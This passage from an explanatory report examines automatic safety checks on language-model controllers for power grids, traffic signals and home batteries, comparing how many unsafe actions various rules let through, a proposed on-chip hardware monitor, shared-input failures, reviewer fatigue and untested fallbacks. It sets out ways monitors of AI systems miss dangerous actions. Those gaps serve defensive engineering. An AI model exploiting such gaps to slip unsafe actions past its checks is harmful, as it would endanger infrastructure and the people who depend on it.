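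*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules on actions already known to be unsafe. Of these actions, 558 came from a small simulated grid and 11,311 came from simulated buildings with batteries, where the limits applied to battery charge and the power lines feeding the buildings.

| The check allows an action if… | Grid: unsafe actions let through | Buildings: unsafe actions let through |
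|---|---|---|
| The total violation does not rise | 108 (19%) | 7,204 (64%) |
| The worst single violation does not rise | 46 (8%) | 6,761 (60%) |
| Nothing new goes over its limit | 258 (46%) | 432 (4%) |
| Nothing new goes over its limit, and no existing violation gets noticeably worse | 0 | 0 |

The third rule is Zhou and colleagues' version of Grid-Agent's check. It did worst on the grid. When the grid had both voltage and line violations, it let through 63% of 42,410 unsafe actions, while the strictest rule let through none. In the buildings, the third rule did much better than the first two, so an operator could not have ranked the weaker rules from results on one system.

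Zhou and colleagues collected unsafe actions on purpose, so the percentages don't predict error rates in service. The zeros depend on the real equipment behaving exactly like the simulation. The strictest rule allows an existing violation to grow by 5% at each step, so an overload could in theory grow by about 48% over eight steps (1.05⁸ − 1).

The strictest rule in the table also helped the grid recover. Zhou and colleagues gave a 14-billion-weight language model 24 overloaded situations, five times each. The model resolved all 120 runs with this rule, 113 with the Grid-Agent-style rule and 96 with a rule based on the total. When the software rejects a proposal, the model must suggest another, which may be better. But an all-or-nothing rule, which accepts only actions that end every violation at once, blocked every recovery.

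Two models of about 8 billion weights also succeeded in all 15 attempts on the grid with the strictest rule. They would fit on an 8 GB board if compressed to 4 bits per weight. Each check took at most 30 milliseconds on one ordinary processor core, so an edge device could probably run the check too, at least for a network this small.

### A monitor built onto the chip

In *3D Guard-Layer*, Kurshan, Xie and Franzon (2025) propose putting the check in the edge device's own hardware. They would stack a second layer of silicon on the AI chip, with direct connections to sensors for heat, power and activity. Unusual heat or activity might reveal an attack, for example when a manipulated image makes one part of the chip work much harder than normal. The extra layer would also run "shadow" models that perform the same task and could replace the main model if it seems compromised.

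This is still a design proposal, with the software outlined in pseudocode and no test results. An operator could not add such a layer to a board already in a cabinet. The shadow models are also learned, so the backup lacks the simplicity that makes Simplex easy to verify. An unusual temperature may be a useful warning, but a model can give a wrong answer while its chip behaves normally.

### When the check fails with the model

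Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats two protections together. Suppose a model makes a dangerous proposal once in 1,000 decisions, and the check misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in a million decisions. Now suppose that 5% of the dangerous proposals come from a faulty reading that the check also uses, and that it misses all of these:

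0.001 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000051

A dangerous action would get through about once in 20,000 decisions. At 10,000 junctions with a 90-second cycle, that would mean roughly 490 dangerous actions a day instead of 10. Improving the check's logic would barely help, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the sensor reading that the model and the check share. Adding a second sensor would help much more. Software that repairs corrupted readings may also help, unless the model and the check both rely on the same bad repair.

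A power-flow simulation can miss the model's errors if both rely on the same incorrect operator records. If a crew closed a switch by hand and nobody recorded it, the model plans for the wrong grid and the simulation tests the plan on that same grid. In *Virtual Traffic Police*, the verifier is another language-model call that reads the same incident report, so a false report can cause errors in both. Kurshan and colleagues allow for shadow models with their own sensors, which would avoid this shared input, although both layers would still share the device's power supply and heat.

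A check can miss other hazards because nobody included them in it. An action can keep every line within its limits and still send power into a line that a crew is repairing. The simulations in *Grid-Agent* and *SiLR* calculate the grid's settled state after an action, so they would miss a brief surge during switching. A check inside each home would miss the combined peak from 20,000 batteries.

### What needless blocking costs

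A check that rejects too many proposals may be harmless or dangerous, depending on what happens when a proposal is not carried out. At a junction, rejecting 2% of good proposals would return the signals to their ordinary timing for about 19 of the day's 960 cycles, and some drivers would wait longer. On an overloaded grid, there may be no safe state to return to. The all-or-nothing rule in *SiLR* left the lines overloaded in every trial, and a real line that stays overloaded can overheat and sag.

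Frequent false rejections also tempt staff to loosen the limits or switch off the check. An operator can reduce this risk by running the check for some months without letting it block anything, then reviewing what it would have rejected. The review shows how often the check would interfere in normal conditions, but probably gives little information about storms and major faults.

### Can people supervise thousands of devices?

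People can review only a tiny share of a large fleet's decisions. If each of 10,000 devices sent one decision a day for approval and each review took 30 seconds, the reviews would take 83 hours a day, which is six hours each for about 14 people. If each device sent a decision on every 90-second signal cycle, they would take 80,000 hours a day.

The operator could send people only the proposals that the check flags as doubtful. If it flagged one in 1,000, the fleet would still produce 9,600 a day for review, enough to occupy about as many staff as before. The staff would also never see a dangerous proposal that the check had wrongly approved.

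People may stop questioning advice that is nearly always right. If one in 1,000 proposals is dangerous, someone who reviews 720 a day sees a dangerous one less than once a day on average. Showing reviewers the camera image or a separate meter reading beside the model's description would help, though it would slow each review. The operator can also insert known bad proposals to measure how many the reviewers catch, as airports do with false images of weapons in X-ray screening.

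People are better suited to supervising the fleet as a whole than to checking individual decisions. They can set the limits, investigate unusual patterns and decide when to withdraw a model. But they can't prevent a harmful action that takes effect within seconds, so the automatic check has to work without them.

### Is the fallback still there?

The nine agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional or manual operation, but a fallback that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. Engineers estimate this risk with a standard approximation:

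share of time broken ≈ failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

Suppose a fallback develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, and staff repair any fault they find in a test. With yearly tests, the fallback is broken 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 5% of the time, so in a fleet of 10,000 sites, about 500 have no working fallback at any moment. Monthly tests reduce this to about 42 sites. If nobody tests for ten years, about 63% of the fallbacks will have failed, and the operator might not discover this until a bad update forces the whole fleet to switch to them.

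A fallback that works mechanically may still have outdated settings. A signal plan from before a new shopping centre opened could cause long queues, so engineers have to keep retiming the plan even while the model controls the signals. Running the fallback plan for a few hours at each site would show whether it still suits the traffic, though it would add some delay.

Staff need practice too. Wei and colleagues note that cities now send police officers to direct traffic after an accident, which is slow and labour-intensive. A city that used a language model instead for several years might save money on officers but have few people with recent experience when the model fails.

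Switching a whole fleet to its fallback can itself be dangerous. If a safety rule stops the 20,000 home batteries in the same second while they are charging, the grid loses 100 MW of demand. The operator would have to stagger ordinary shutdowns but still let any battery stop immediately if it overheats.
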